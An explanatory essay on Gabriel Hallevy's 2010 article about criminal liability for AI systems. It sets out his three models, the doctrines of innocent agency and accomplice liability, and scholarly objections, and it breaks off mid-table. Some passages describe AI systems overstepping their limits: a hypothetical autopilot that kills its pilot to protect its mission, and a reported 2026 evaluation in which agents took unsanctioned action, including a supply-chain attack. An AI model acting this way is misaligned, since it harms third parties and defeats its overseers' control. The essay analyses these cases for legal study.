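# Gabriel Hallevy's "Virtual Criminal Responsibility" (Original Law Review, 2010)

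## What is the article, and what must a reader know to follow it?

"Virtual Criminal Responsibility" is a 2010 article by the Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, published in the Original Law Review, an Australian journal. It is about who is criminally responsible when an artificial intelligence system does something the criminal law forbids, for example when a trading program commits a fraud or a factory robot kills a worker. Hallevy counts the system itself as a suspect, along with the more obvious ones, the programmer who built it and the user who set it to work.

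His answer consists of three models. In the perpetration-by-another model, the AI entity (his term for an artificial intelligence system, whether software or robot) is a tool, and the offender is the programmer or user who used it to commit the offence. The natural-probable-consequence model makes programmers and users liable for an offence they never planned if it was a natural and probable result of their conduct. Under the direct responsibility model, the AI entity itself is guilty if a prosecutor can prove against it everything the offence requires. The abstract of a later paper, Hallevy's *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019), lists the same three models and places them "within the current definitions of criminal law". The 2010 article likewise applies existing rules to AI entities rather than proposing a new code for them.

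Hallevy, born in 1973, teaches criminal law at Ono Academic College, near Tel Aviv. He was a senior lecturer there when the article came out and became a full professor in 2013. In 2008 he published a book in Hebrew, more than 800 pages long, on complicity, the part of criminal law that covers several people taking part in one offence. The article's first two models come directly from that field, with a machine replacing one of the people.

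The word "virtual" in the title can mislead, because lawyers more often use it for crime on computer networks or inside simulated worlds. *Is There Such a Thing as "Virtual Crime"?*, an article in the California Criminal Law Review, is about cybercrime and whether it needs a category of liability of its own. *Criminal Law in Virtual Worlds*, an essay for the University of Chicago Legal Forum, asks when a player's conduct in an online game amounts to a real-world crime. Hallevy's subject is different, as a 2021 article in the journal of the New South Wales Bar Association makes clear. That article, Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, cites Hallevy page by page and attaches "virtual" to the responsibility: each of the three models is a "virtual responsibility model", meaning a way of assigning responsibility for what an AI entity does. The harm itself can be as physical as a broken arm.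 (The two senses do meet in a chapter Hallevy published in 2018, on intellectual property offences by AI entities in virtual and augmented reality.)

### The publication record

Sandstone Academic Press published *The Original Law Review* in Melbourne, and HeinOnline, a subscription database of legal periodicals, has its full text for 2005 to 2011. Hallevy's article is in volume 6, but citations differ on its year and page numbers. Bar News gives the year as 2010 and places the article in issue 1, starting at page 6. *Criminal Liability of Autonomous Agents*, by Freitas, Andrade and Novais of the University of Minho in Portugal, gives the same year and issue, with pages 6 to 27. So does *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper about AI agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime. Another citation gives the year as 2011 and the starting page as 121.

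The first version is much better supported. Krook's footnote adds little if he took the reference from the Portuguese paper, which he may have done, since the footnote also cites that paper. Bar News is stronger evidence because eight of its footnotes cite specific pages of Hallevy's article, all between 11 and 21. Those pages fit an article running from page 6 to page 27, but not one that begins at page 121. Hallevy also supports the 2010 date, having written that his first articles on the subject came out in the United States and Australia that year. The date 2011 probably comes from SSRN, a website where scholars post copies of their papers, since the copy there is dated 8 May 2011. Page 121 has no similarly obvious explanation and looks like an error.

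Those eight footnotes also show roughly how the article is laid out. The first model begins around page 11 and the second around page 13. The third runs from page 17 to at least page 21, so the machine's guilt gets nearly as much space as the guilt of programmers and users combined.

### Act, mind and the innocent agent

All three models rest on the old rule that a court normally needs both an *actus reus* and a *mens rea* to convict someone of a crime. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), in a summary of Hallevy's models, defines these as an action and a mental intent. Those definitions are useful but too narrow. *Is There Such a Thing as "Virtual Crime"?* explains that the Anglo-American tradition divides a crime into conduct, mental state, attendant circumstances and a forbidden result. The actus reus, or external element, covers all of these except the mental state, and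 the mens rea, or mental element, includes more than intent.

If a man sends his six-year-old to fetch a bicycle from the neighbour's yard, meaning to keep it, the conduct is wheeling the bicycle away. The neighbour's ownership of the bicycle is a circumstance, and without it there is no theft. Some offences also require a result, as murder requires a death. The mental element of theft is, roughly, a dishonest intention to keep what belongs to somebody else.

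The child has now done everything on the external side of the crime, but thinks the bicycle is the father's and is in any case too young to be convicted. The father has all the dishonesty the offence could require, but he stayed at home and did not take the bicycle himself. Neither of them has personally supplied both the external and the mental side of the crime.

The doctrine of innocent agency closes this gap. Bar News describes it as the way the common law holds someone liable for an offence when they did not physically carry out some or all of it. The journal's first example is a young child induced to do the act. The child's act counts as the father's own, so he is a "principal in the first degree", meaning the thief rather than someone who helped a thief. The other example is a smuggler who sends drugs by airline, which unknowingly carries them across the border.

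In English law, according to Krook, an agent is innocent if they are under ten, have a defence of insanity, or act without the mental element that the offence requires. The age limit differs between countries, and Freitas and colleagues note that the Portuguese criminal code exempts everyone under sixteen. A twelve-year-old sent for the bicycle in Lisbon therefore could not be convicted. In London the same child might be guilty of theft, and the father would then be an accessory, a person who helps or encourages another's crime.

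Krook's historical example is the case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder even though his wife gave the child the apple. She was guilty of nothing because she did not know about the poison. The example is slightly awkward because Saunders meant his wife to eat the apple, not pass it on, so he did not use her as his instrument in the way the father uses the six-year-old.

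Krook gives a modern example that fits better. An attack is split into errands: one person buys fertiliser, another rents storage space, and another buys tickets to a big match. Each errand is legal, and nobody running one knows about the others. These people are adults of sound mind, so they are innocent agents only because they don't know the plan, and would stop being so once they learned it. In Krook's scenario, an AI agent assigns the errands on a user's orders, so the machine is above the humans in the chain. Hallevy's first model puts the machine at the bottom, in the child's position. Freitas and colleagues report that the model compares the AI entity to a child, a mentally incompetent person, or someone who lacks a criminal state of mind.

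Innocent agency requires a guilty person behind the innocent one, and sometimes no such person exists. Freitas and colleagues borrow an example from the legal scholar Kevin Saunders, in which an athlete makes sure that the field is clear, throws a javelin, and kills a bystander. The throw caused the death, and it counts as an act because it was voluntary. Courts do not treat movements outside a person's control as acts. But the athlete had no mens rea and nobody else was directing the throw, so nobody is guilty of a crime.

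### Intention, knowledge and negligence

The mental element of a crime has grades, and each offence specifies which grade a prosecutor must prove. The table of contents of Hallevy's *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015) divides the subject into general intent, negligence and strict liability, and lists cognition (knowing) and volition (wanting) separately under general intent.

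The father who sends the child for the neighbour's bicycle because he wants it acts with intention. If the bicycle is instead blocking his path and he tells the child to roll it into the river, he would be happy for it to survive, but he knows it won't. That knowledge is enough for many offences, even though he doesn't want the result.

Negligence requires neither. Suppose the father owns an identical bicycle and sends the child for it without checking which one is in which yard. He believes he is collecting his own property. A reasonable person would have checked, so he is careless, but he is not a thief because nobody can steal by carelessness. Negligence supports a conviction only for offences that allow for it.

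Manslaughter is the main example, and it requires much more than ordinary carelessness. Bar News, relying on a 2010 New South Wales judgment, gives the Australian test. The conduct must fall very far below the care that a reasonable person would have taken, carry a high risk of death or really serious injury, and be negligent enough to deserve treatment as a crime. If the father had sent the six-year-old across a motorway for the bicycle, with fatal results, a jury might well have to consider whether his conduct met this test. The difference between knowing and failing to notice will matter a good deal for programmers, who seldom want their systems to hurt anyone.

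Strict liability offences are at the bottom of the scale, because the prosecutor need not prove any of these mental states. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* gives speeding as its example. A driver who misread the speedometer has still committed the offence.

Lawyers also use "mens rea" in two senses. In its special sense, as Freitas and colleagues explain, it means the particular state of mind that an offence requires, such as an intention to kill or knowledge that goods are stolen. In its general sense it means fault, or culpability. The offender could have been expected to act otherwise, and the court can fairly condemn them for not doing so. If the six-year-old knew that the bicycle was the neighbour's and wanted it anyway, the child would have the state of mind that theft requires. A court still could not convict, because the law does not regard a six-year-old as a fit object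 of blame. Much of the argument over Hallevy's third model is about whether a machine could likewise have the required internal states without being a fit object of blame.

### What the 2010 articles were for

In the preface to his 2015 book, Hallevy wrote that he had published "a few articles" in the USA and Australia in 2010 on the aspects of the subject that seemed important for opening an academic discussion. He did not list them. "Virtual Criminal Responsibility" is the Australian one. The American ones surely include *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the better-known article, in the Akron Intellectual Property Journal, and *I, Robot – I, Criminal*, in a law and technology journal at Syracuse.

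The articles' main idea, according to Hallevy, was that criminal law should adapt to technology rather than change it. Each article drew dozens of comments. He then wrote *When Robots Kill* (2013), which covers only physical robots and homicide. His 2015 book extends the theory to every type of advanced AI system and every type of offence.

The preface also states the thesis conditionally. Hallevy allows that perhaps no machine should bear criminal liability, but says of such liability that "this odd and weird consequence is inevitable" unless legislators change the basic definitions of criminal law. This claim is more about the definitions than about robots, so a reader who finds the idea of guilty software absurd can accept it and conclude that the definitions need revising. It is also milder than the position Bar News reports from page 16 of the 2010 article, which is that an AI entity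 that was more than an innocent agent should itself be held criminally liable, in addition to the programmer or user.

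## When does the article hold the programmer or user responsible?

Hallevy discusses programmers and users first, on pages 11 to 16. Their responsibility depends on what they intended and whether the AI entity kept to it. This section relies mainly on Bar News for those pages, but Bar News leaves out Hallevy's examples, so the robots and autopilot below come from the Akron article, which also appeared in Turkish as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (Hallevy, 2018).

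### The machine as a tool

In the perpetration-by-another model, the AI entity is merely an innocent agent with no human attributes (page 11). Ahern (2015), who also cites Hallevy's article for this model in *International criminal law and autonomous weapons*, describes the machine's role more precisely, as able to carry out the physical elements of an offence but unable to form the mental ones. The machine is therefore like the six-year-old sent for the bicycle, and the guilty state of mind has to come from a human.

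The human held responsible can be the programmer or the user. In the Akron article, a programmer writes software that makes a robot burn down a factory at night, when nobody is there. A user buys a servant robot that obeys its master's every order, and orders it to attack anyone who breaks into the house. Although the robots carry out the acts, the programmer is guilty of arson and the user of assault, because the criminal intention was theirs. Bar News, following the criminal lawyers Gless, Silverman and Weigend, also holds a programmer responsible if he knows that the robot will hurt someone.

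The model does not cover an offence that results from what the AI entity has learned for itself, or one that nobody designed the software to commit. In both cases, no human had the offence in mind, so the prosecutor has no guilty state of mind to combine with the machine's conduct. Bar News gives no page number for these two limits, but Hallevy states them in almost the same words in the Akron article, so they are probably his.

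The Akron article adds a stranger limit, that the model suits cases where the offender doesn't use the AI entity's advanced capabilities or where the entity is an old one that has none. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary innocent agency, which does not depend on how capable the agent is. An airline that unwittingly carries drugs can be an innocent agent even though it is far more capable than the smuggler who uses it. If a fraudster tells a very capable system to empty someone's bank account and leaves the method to the system, it would be odd for the system's ingenuity to reduce the fraudster's liability. Perhaps Hallevy means only that such a system might be guilty as well.

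Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, doubts that innocent agency is the right doctrine. Coco writes about war crimes and similar offences rather than domestic law, but the point applies to both. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers someone who commits a crime "through another person", and Ahern likens Hallevy's model to that rule. Coco objects that an AI system is an instrument, not a person used as one, so its user commits the crime directly, much as if they had pulled a trigger.

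Coco adds that the distinction matters little, since the human is a perpetrator either way. It matters more for Hallevy, who compares the AI entity both to a child and to a burglar's screwdriver. No court needs innocent agency to convict a burglar who uses a screwdriver, so if that is the better comparison, the model gives the right answer but uses innocent agency unnecessarily. The child is a more useful comparison for his later argument, because children grow up and become responsible for what they do.

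### Offences nobody planned

The natural-probable-consequence model applies when programmers or users are deeply involved in the AI entity's daily activities but do not intend to commit an offence through it (page 13). In the Akron article's main example, an automatic pilot has instructions to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm ahead, the system classifies this as a threat to the mission and acts to stop it, perhaps by cutting off the pilot's air or firing the ejection seat, and the pilot dies. In another example, security software breaks into websites it has classed as dangerous and destroys the programs it finds there.

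Hallevy holds programmers responsible for an offence they did not want if a reasonable person would have known that it was a natural and probable consequence of what they were doing. His wording is slightly inconsistent. *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, 2022) restates his test as one in which programmers "are required to know" that the offence is such a consequence. Taken literally, that would require actual knowledge, which is more than negligence. But Hallevy's Akron article defines a negligent person as someone who should have known and did not, so he presumably means that programmers have a duty to know.

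Hallevy holds criminal programmers liable for more serious offences than careless programmers. The autopilot's programmer was negligent in putting no limit on the taking of human life, and is liable only for an offence of negligence, if the legal system has one. For the pilot's death, that means negligent homicide at most. Another programmer sends an AI entity to rob a bank. The plan doesn't include killing anyone, but the machine kills a person who resists. Hallevy would convict this programmer of the robbery and of a homicide offence that requires knowledge or intent, such as murder, because he considers a criminal plan dangerous in a way that carelessness is not.

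### The American rule on accomplices

The harsher treatment comes from American law. The rule is usually stated as making an accomplice responsible for whatever the main offender did as a "natural and probable consequence" of the criminal scheme. It is stated this way in Cetient's *People v. Woods*, with the wording taken from a textbook by LaFave and Scott. Bar News and the Akron article both cite *People v. Prettyman*, a 1996 California Supreme Court decision.

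According to Quimbee's *People v. Prettyman*, Richard Prettyman beat a homeless man, Gaylord Van Camp, to death with a pipe in July 1992. Witnesses heard Debra Bray encouraging him to "get" Van Camp, and the state charged both with murder. The trial judge told the jury that Bray was guilty if she had helped with the murder, or if the murder was a natural and probable consequence of another offence she had helped with. The judge did not say what that other offence might be. The Supreme Court held that a judge must identify and describe this "target offense" for the jury, according to a later judgment on Alexi, a legal research site.

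A conviction under this rule therefore requires that the accomplice helped with a target crime, knowing of the criminal purpose and meaning to further it, as the *Prettyman* judgment on Alexi explains. A confederate must then have committed a different crime that was a natural and probable consequence of the target crime.

The bank programmer fits the accomplice rule fairly well, because robbery is the target crime. The autopilot's programmer does not, because they had no criminal purpose and helped with no crime, so a Californian judge would have no target offence to describe to the jury. A court would convict them under ordinary criminal negligence, without needing the accomplice rule. Bar News calls the model "similar to the concept of criminal negligence in Australian law", which is true of the autopilot case but not the bank case. The model combines two different rules, one much harsher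 than the other.

### One fire and five programmers

Hallevy's example of a factory robot, with a night watchman added, can show how much the programmer's responsibility depends on their state of mind. In every version, the robot uses a cutting torch on a storeroom door at night, the factory burns down and the watchman dies.

In Hallevy's example, a programmer writes software to burn down a factory. Under the perpetration-by-another model, the programmer is guilty of arson. If the programmer also meant the software to kill its watchman, the programmer is guilty of murder as well.

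Suppose the programmer wanted only an open door but knew that the torch would set the building alight. The same model applies, at least for offences for which knowledge is a sufficient mental state, because the robot is still doing what the programmer knew it would do.

A third programmer is a thief who sent the robot to steal the stock and did not plan a fire. Here the natural-probable-consequence model applies in its harsh form. The programmer is guilty of the theft, and is also guilty of the fire and the death as if they had been intentional, provided they were natural and probable results of the plan. That is easy to argue for the fire, since the robot was carrying a cutting torch, but harder for the death if the thief had good reason to think the building was empty.

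The fourth programmer built the robot to clear blocked doorways and carelessly never tested it near anything flammable. They planned no crime, so they can be guilty only of an offence of negligence. For the watchman's death, that offence is manslaughter, but skipping a test might not be negligent enough to meet the New South Wales standard.

The last programmer tested the robot thoroughly, and months later it learned from experience to use the torch on doors that stuck. This programmer is not guilty under either model. If anyone is convicted, it must be the robot, under the direct responsibility model.

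The contrast is sharpest between the thief and the careless programmer, whose software could contain the same flaw. The thief could face a murder conviction, while the programmer might not be convicted of anything. Hallevy can fairly reply that the thief chose to commit a crime and should bear more of the risk, but that justifies a heavier penalty more easily than it justifies treating an unplanned death as an intended one.

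### Is the harm probable enough?

"Probable" has a looser meaning in this doctrine than in ordinary speech. In the California Supreme Court's *People v. Medina* (2009), a verbal challenge led to a fistfight, after which one of the group shot the victim dead. The court upheld the murder convictions of two others who had joined only in the fight. It was enough that a reasonable person might have contemplated a killing as a possible consequence, even if it was not strongly probable. A killing during a bank robbery would easily meet that standard.

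Responsibility for learning systems is harder to decide because it depends heavily on how specifically a court describes what happened. Hardly anyone could foresee that an autopilot would cut off a pilot's air because of a storm. But a reasonable programmer could foresee that a system ordered to protect its mission, with no limits on how, might harm anyone who got in the way. If that general description is enough, almost every developer of a learning system could be held responsible, because these systems can always be expected to do something unplanned. Almost no developer could be held responsible if the prosecutor has to show that the specific event was foreseeable.

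Coco sees the same difficulty in international law, where developers and commanders can argue that they could not have anticipated the system's behaviour. One of Coco's scenarios suggests a partial answer. A general sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and it destroys a school. Coco discusses the general mainly in terms of recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk), but the facts also bear on negligence, because the earlier incidents make the harm foreseeable even if nobody can explain how the weapon selects its targets. A court could likewise look at a system's record and testing without deciding whether AI in general is predictable. However, the model would then work much less well for a system's first accident than for later ones.

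It can also be unclear which programmer should have foreseen the offense. Ahern points out that one team usually builds an autonomous weapon and another operates it. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam imagine a self-driving car that kills a widow. The company behind the car employs 2,000 programmers and bought the hardware from a cheap manufacturer with a history of safety violations. They argue that the manufacturer would escape liability under all three of Hallevy's models. They also point out that outsiders can modify open-source code after its release.

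These objections barely weaken the perpetration-by-another model, because a prosecutor can look for whoever had the criminal intention, however large the team. They are more serious for negligence, where each person may have made only a small mistake. In practice, the nearest human may be blamed. *Are programmers in or out of control*, a 2024 book chapter, recounts that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the driver, although there had also been failings in the programming.

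### Can a machine be the confederate?

The accomplice rule was made for human accomplices, who can themselves be guilty of the unplanned crime. Coco examines a similar doctrine, extended joint criminal enterprise, which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed. It makes the members of a criminal plan liable for a crime outside the plan if that crime was a "natural and foreseeable consequence". Some scholars hope to use it against the developers and users of AI systems. Coco is not persuaded, because the doctrine still requires somebody to commit the further crime. If a machine without legal personality did everything, or if the mental element of the further crime is missing, there is no further crime for which the others can be liable.

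The bank programmer in Hallevy's example faces a serious problem because the AI entity is not always guilty under Hallevy's model. It is liable alongside the human only if it was more than an innocent agent (p. 16). It is not liable if it knew nothing of the criminal prohibition.

The accomplice rule requires a guilty confederate, and the robot can be one only if it is itself guilty. If the robot is innocent, the doctrine of innocent agency could still treat its act of killing as the programmer's own, but it cannot supply an intention to kill that the programmer never had. The harsh half of the model therefore seems to depend on the robot's own guilt, which Hallevy still has to establish. Other rules might fill the gap, such as the felony-murder rule in many American states, under which a robber can be guilty of murder for a death during the robbery. But a prosecutor who relies on that rule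 does not need Hallevy's model.

The accomplice rule has also weakened since 2010. A 2019 Californian appeal judgment on Alexi describes the *Prettyman* rule as the law "before this amendment", most likely referring to the 2018 statute that stopped the state from using the rule to convict accomplices of murder. The International Criminal Court's statute does not include extended joint criminal enterprise, and Coco reports serious doubts about the doctrine's basis in customary law. The careless programmer would usually escape liability at the international level too, because negligence is generally not enough for a war crime. Coco suggests that lowering the standard to include negligence could help close the gap.

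Recent American proposals focus on developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). That sounds like civil liability, meaning compensation rather than punishment, though the description leaves this unclear. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is plainly civil because it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

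## Can the AI system itself be guilty?

The last of the five programmers tested the robot thoroughly, and months later it taught itself to burn through stuck doors. No human is guilty of the watchman's death. Under the direct responsibility model the robot might be, because this model does not depend on any particular programmer or user (page 17, as Bar News cites it) and looks only at the AI entity. Hallevy's argument for it is short:

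1. Anyone who satisfies both the actus reus and the mens rea of an offence is criminally responsible for it. There is no further condition.
2. An AI entity can satisfy both.
3. So an AI entity that does satisfy both is criminally responsible, and its responsibility is no different from a human's (page 21).

Bar News also reports a claim from page 19 that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden. Hallevy's Akron article shows why he needs this claim. The first premise has at least one exception, a six-year-old who knowingly takes a neighbour's bicycle, traditionally because a young child cannot tell right from wrong. Hallevy uses the claim about algorithms to try to keep AI entities out of that exception.

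Bar News gives only this outline. Hallevy develops it in the Akron article, starting with what it would mean for a machine to know or intend something.

### What a machine would have to know

The act is the easier of the two elements of a crime to establish. For Hallevy, an AI entity that swings a hydraulic arm into a bystander has committed the act of assault, and one with a duty to act can commit an offence by doing nothing. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, would call this a "thin" definition of an act, which covers any movement that another agent has not conclusively determined. A "thick" definition also requires the ability to set one's own goals, which they thought no robot had in 2016.

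Hallevy defines knowledge as taking in factual data through the senses and understanding it. A machine's cameras, microphones and touch sensors take in data and its processor analyses it, which he considers close enough to what a brain does with signals from the eyes and ears. Specific intent, the most demanding mental element, means having the purpose that some event should happen, and he counts a programmed goal as such a purpose. He considers creativity irrelevant, since people who lack it can still be convicted. Emotions matter only for a few offences, such as hate crimes, and Hallevy accepts that a machine without hatred cannot commit those.

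On these definitions, the robot with the torch intended to open a door and did not intend to kill anyone. If its software predicted that the building would burn with the watchman inside, the robot had knowledge, which is enough for many offences. If nothing in the software represented fire, the only possible charge is negligence. Gless and colleagues doubt that negligence makes sense for a machine, because standards of care are designed for humans and a robot cannot foresee consequences that nobody programmed it to foresee. The robot and its programmer may therefore both be innocent. The direct responsibility model may not help much with accidents that no human foresaw, because the machine often won't have foreseen them either.

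The definitions also seem inconsistent with Hallevy's own animal examples. He writes that a spider can move but cannot have mens rea, so its bite is no crime, and that a parrot that repeats an insult cannot be liable for defamation. But a spider senses the fly in its web and acts to catch it. If processing sensory data counts as understanding, and any goal counts as intention, it is hard to see why the spider lacks mens rea. Hallevy needs a more demanding definition of understanding to exclude the spider, and would then have to show that software meets it.

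### The death in the motorcycle factory

Hallevy opens the Akron article with the 1981 death of a 37-year-old worker, killed by a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory. He treats the death as proof that AI entities are already dangerous. According to Hallevy, the robot mistook the man for a threat to its mission and calculated that the most efficient way to remove the threat was to push him into an adjacent machine. It did this with its hydraulic arm and went back to work. Hallevy asks who should answer for this cold-blooded and premeditated killing.

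A robot that reasoned like this would have had something close to knowledge and intention, but the usual account of the accident is different. Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant, went inside the safety fence to work on a robot he had not completely switched off, and its arm pushed him into a neighbouring machine. Industrial robots of that period repeated set movements, and nothing in this account suggests that the robot could classify a man as a threat or even detect that he was there. By Hallevy's own definitions, it had no mens rea. The death raises questions about fences, switches and the employer's precautions.

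Bar News mentions the similar death of Michael Payne, a factory worker in the United States, and remarks that the appeal court in 1997 failed to discuss the machine's criminal liability. The court had little reason to, since the dispute was about whether the robot's design was a product defect. It ruled for the manufacturer and found that Payne should not have approached the robot without proper safety precautions.

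### Defences and sentences for machines

If a machine can commit a crime, it should presumably have defences as well, and Hallevy applies most of the human ones to machines. A police robot that obeys an order to make an unlawful arrest has the same defence as a human officer, provided that the order was not obviously illegal. Hallevy would treat a computer virus that disrupts the operating system as a form of intoxication. He also asks whether a malfunction that impairs a machine's analysis could support a defence of insanity.

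Allowing malfunction as a defence could excuse most of the machines that the model is meant to hold liable. When a machine injures someone, its makers will usually say that it malfunctioned. The machine would then be guilty only when it was working properly, and in many of those cases a human designed it to do what it did. The robot with the torch is a borderline case, because nothing in it broke but nobody would say that it was working properly.

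Hallevy also allows AI entities to be accomplices and instigators. If one AI entity programs another to commit an offence, the first can be a perpetrator-through-another.

For sentencing, Hallevy asks what a penalty means to a human, how it would affect an AI entity, and which practical measure would have the same meaning. The death penalty becomes deletion of the software. Prison becomes a fixed period out of use, during which a surgical robot, for example, loses its freedom to take part in operations. A suspended sentence is an entry in the state's records, as it is for a human, and community service is work for the public. The machine pays a fine from its own property if it has any, and otherwise in labour.

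Hallevy requires only that the records identify the offender precisely, but this is difficult for software that runs in thousands of copies. Deleting one copy is a weak equivalent of the death penalty if the others keep running, and deleting all of them punishes copies that committed no offense.

### Is a guilty state of mind enough?

Cappellini, in *Machina delinquere non potest?* (2019), concedes to Hallevy that machines represent the world, predict results and pursue them, so their conduct can look intentional from the outside. Cappellini calls this a bloodless intention. When an ordinary adult acts intentionally, courts assign blame because they presume that the adult could have chosen differently. Nothing in our experience supports the same presumption about machines, which do not form selfish goals and sacrifice other people's interests to them. Cappellini acknowledges that nobody has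 proved free will in humans either, but people treat one another as able to choose and do not extend this to machines.

This objection has a constitutional basis in Germany. Gless and colleagues cite a 1952 judgment in which the Federal Court of Justice held that adults may be blamed for breaking the law because they can choose right over wrong. In 2009 the Constitutional Court said that even a constitutional amendment could not abolish the principle of blameworthiness. Hallevy's first premise is therefore false in German law.

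Hallevy replies that criminal liability requires only the two elements, for humans, corporations and machines alike, so moral blame is not a separate condition. This view has some support, since courts convict people who sincerely believed they were doing right, and strict liability offences need no guilty state of mind. But Hallevy doesn't apply it consistently. He accepts that young children and people with severe mental illness are not guilty, and he explains this partly by their inability to tell right from wrong. That ability is a third condition, or something very like one, so his argument depends on his claim about what algorithms can analyse.

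### Telling right from wrong

Hallevy offered little evidence for that claim in 2010. In the Akron article, he supports it with a footnote to a 2008 paper about a simulator for controlling a wheeled robot. Such a robot can presumably distinguish permitted movements from forbidden ones, but that does not show that it understands wrongdoing, just as a child can stay on the pavement without understanding that theft is wrong.

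Language models make the claim far more plausible because they can discuss right and wrong at length, but that ability does not guarantee good conduct. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a routine cybersecurity evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the evaluation.

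In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI then examined why one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they rely on). An attack alone does not show whether the attacker could tell that it was wrong. But investigators could ask a model this separately, and it might answer that such an attack would be harmful.

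Hallevy could welcome such an answer, and a prosecutor would be glad to have similar evidence against a human defendant. It would also weaken the case against blaming machines, because Gless and colleagues wrote that a robot could be "blamed" if it was able to recognise that its actions were undesirable.

However, the law generally requires the guilty state of mind at the time of the act. The model's answer to a separate question would show that it can produce the right judgment, but not that it did so while attacking. Hallevy describes the insane as unable to control their impulses, as well as unable to tell right from wrong. A system that recognises harm when asked but still attacks might lack control. Cappellini's objection is about whether the machine could have acted otherwise, which its answer would not settle.

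A more practical worry, raised in Bar News, is that the opacity of AI systems would make their mental element very hard to prove to the criminal standard. Experiments on the model could help. Investigators can roughly recreate the situation with one fact changed and see whether the model still acts the same way, which nobody can do with a human defendant. They may therefore learn more about what influenced the model's conduct than a jury usually learns about a human's.

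### What would punishment achieve?

Cappellini finds that none of the usual purposes of punishment works on a machine. Retribution needs someone to blame. Rehabilitation is pointless when an engineer can reprogram the machine. Deterrence fails because machines feel no fear and would not understand another machine's punishment as a warning. Gless and colleagues add that a robot cannot connect what happens to it with its earlier fault. Destroying a robot may look like an execution to a human observer, but it has no comparable effect on the robot unless the robot has a will to live.

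In the Akron article, Hallevy answers that corporations raised the same difficulty and courts solved it by adjusting the penalties. By 2015 he had retreated somewhat. Cappellini notes that Hallevy's book of that year relies only on rehabilitation and incapacitation (making further offences impossible), and objects that Hallevy never explains why these alone still count as punishment.

The objection seems right to me only if we first ask what a conviction adds.

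Deleting a dangerous program prevents further offences without the need for a conviction, as does switching off an unsafe machine. Cappellini points out that the authorities can also put down a dangerous dog without convicting it. A trial would add condemnation, which the machine cannot understand.

Cappellini is less convincing on how isolated the punished machine would be, because earlier in the article he describes machines that pool their experience through cloud computing. A record of one machine's sanction could in principle change how the others behave, though this would update them rather than deter them.

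Perhaps the condemnation is for the benefit of humans. Cappellini mentions a 2018 proposal by Mulligan to let victims take revenge on robots, even by handing the robot over to them, because this could help them psychologically. Courts have tried non-humans before. In the sixteenth century, a court in Autun summoned the local rats for destroying crops, and their lawyer, Chassenée, had the case postponed indefinitely because nobody could fix a date for the rats to appear. Such proceedings might comfort a victim or a town, but they would not make a robot or a rat guilty.

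### The comparison with corporations

Hallevy's best argument comes from the history of corporate liability. Lawyers insisted for centuries that a corporation could not commit a crime because it had neither a body nor a soul. An English court nevertheless imposed criminal liability on one in 1635, and Hallevy regards the results as a success. He sees no substantial legal difference between corporations and AI entities, and ends the Akron article by suggesting that nothing more is needed to hold AI entities criminally liable.

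The United States Supreme Court reasoned in a similar spirit in its 1909 *New York Central* decision, which Bar News quotes. If "the invisible, intangible essence of air, which we term a corporation" can level mountains and run trains, the court said, it can also intend to do so. But in that case the railway's employees had given a customer illegal discounts, and the court attributed their conduct and intentions to the railway. Gless and colleagues explain that the American doctrine covers what a corporation's agents do on its behalf, for its benefit and within their authority. The corporation's guilty mind therefore comes from people. When an AI entity acts without a guilty human behind it, there is no person's guilty mind to attribute to it, and those are the cases for which Hallevy most needs the direct responsibility model.

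Corporate penalties also work by affecting people. A fine costs shareholders money and warns managers. Cappellini compares the corporation to a puppet whose human puppeteers feel the punishment, and an advanced AI system to a trained animal that acts on its own. Punishing the AI system affects no human except perhaps its owner, who cannot steer it away from crime in real time.

This last step is too hasty. Shareholders can't steer employees in real time either, and an owner who might lose an expensive robot has a reason to buy a safer one. Punishing machines could therefore influence people. But a fine or a damages claim against the owner would influence them more directly, without requiring a court to decide what the robot knew.

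The history of corporate crime refutes the idea that only humans can be criminals. In 2019 the Australian Law Reform Commission found that just 25 federal statutes contained 2,898 offences that could apply to corporations, according to Bar News. But this history does not show that existing law already covers machines. Hallevy says lawyers had to develop solutions so that corporations could meet the requirements of criminal liability. The answer to his closing question may be that AI entities need similar solutions, such as a rule on whose knowledge counts as theirs or a statute that makes them liable.

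Hallevy later became more cautious about this. Cappellini contrasts the confident question at the end of the 2010 article with the conclusion of the 2015 book, which repeats the point in its preface that the odd result is inevitable unless the law's definitions change. This argument is a fair challenge to a legal system whose definitions require only an act and a state of mind. It is much weaker where the law already excuses people who cannot understand or control what they do, as Hallevy's own discussion of children and the mentally ill assumes it does.

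## How does it differ from the Akron article, and who has cited it?

Hallevy published his three models in an Australian journal and an American one in the same year, and most later writers have used the American version. Both articles present the same theory, and some of the sentences are identical. They differ most clearly in their labels, their length and how easy they are to obtain.

| | Original Law Review article | Akron article |
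|---|---|---|
| Title | "Virtual Criminal Responsibility" | "The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities – from Science Fiction to Legal Social Control" |
| Journal | Original Law Review, volume 6, issue 1 (Australia) | Akron Intellectual Property Journal, volume 4, issue 2 (United States) |
| First model | Perpetration-by-another | Perpetration-via-another |
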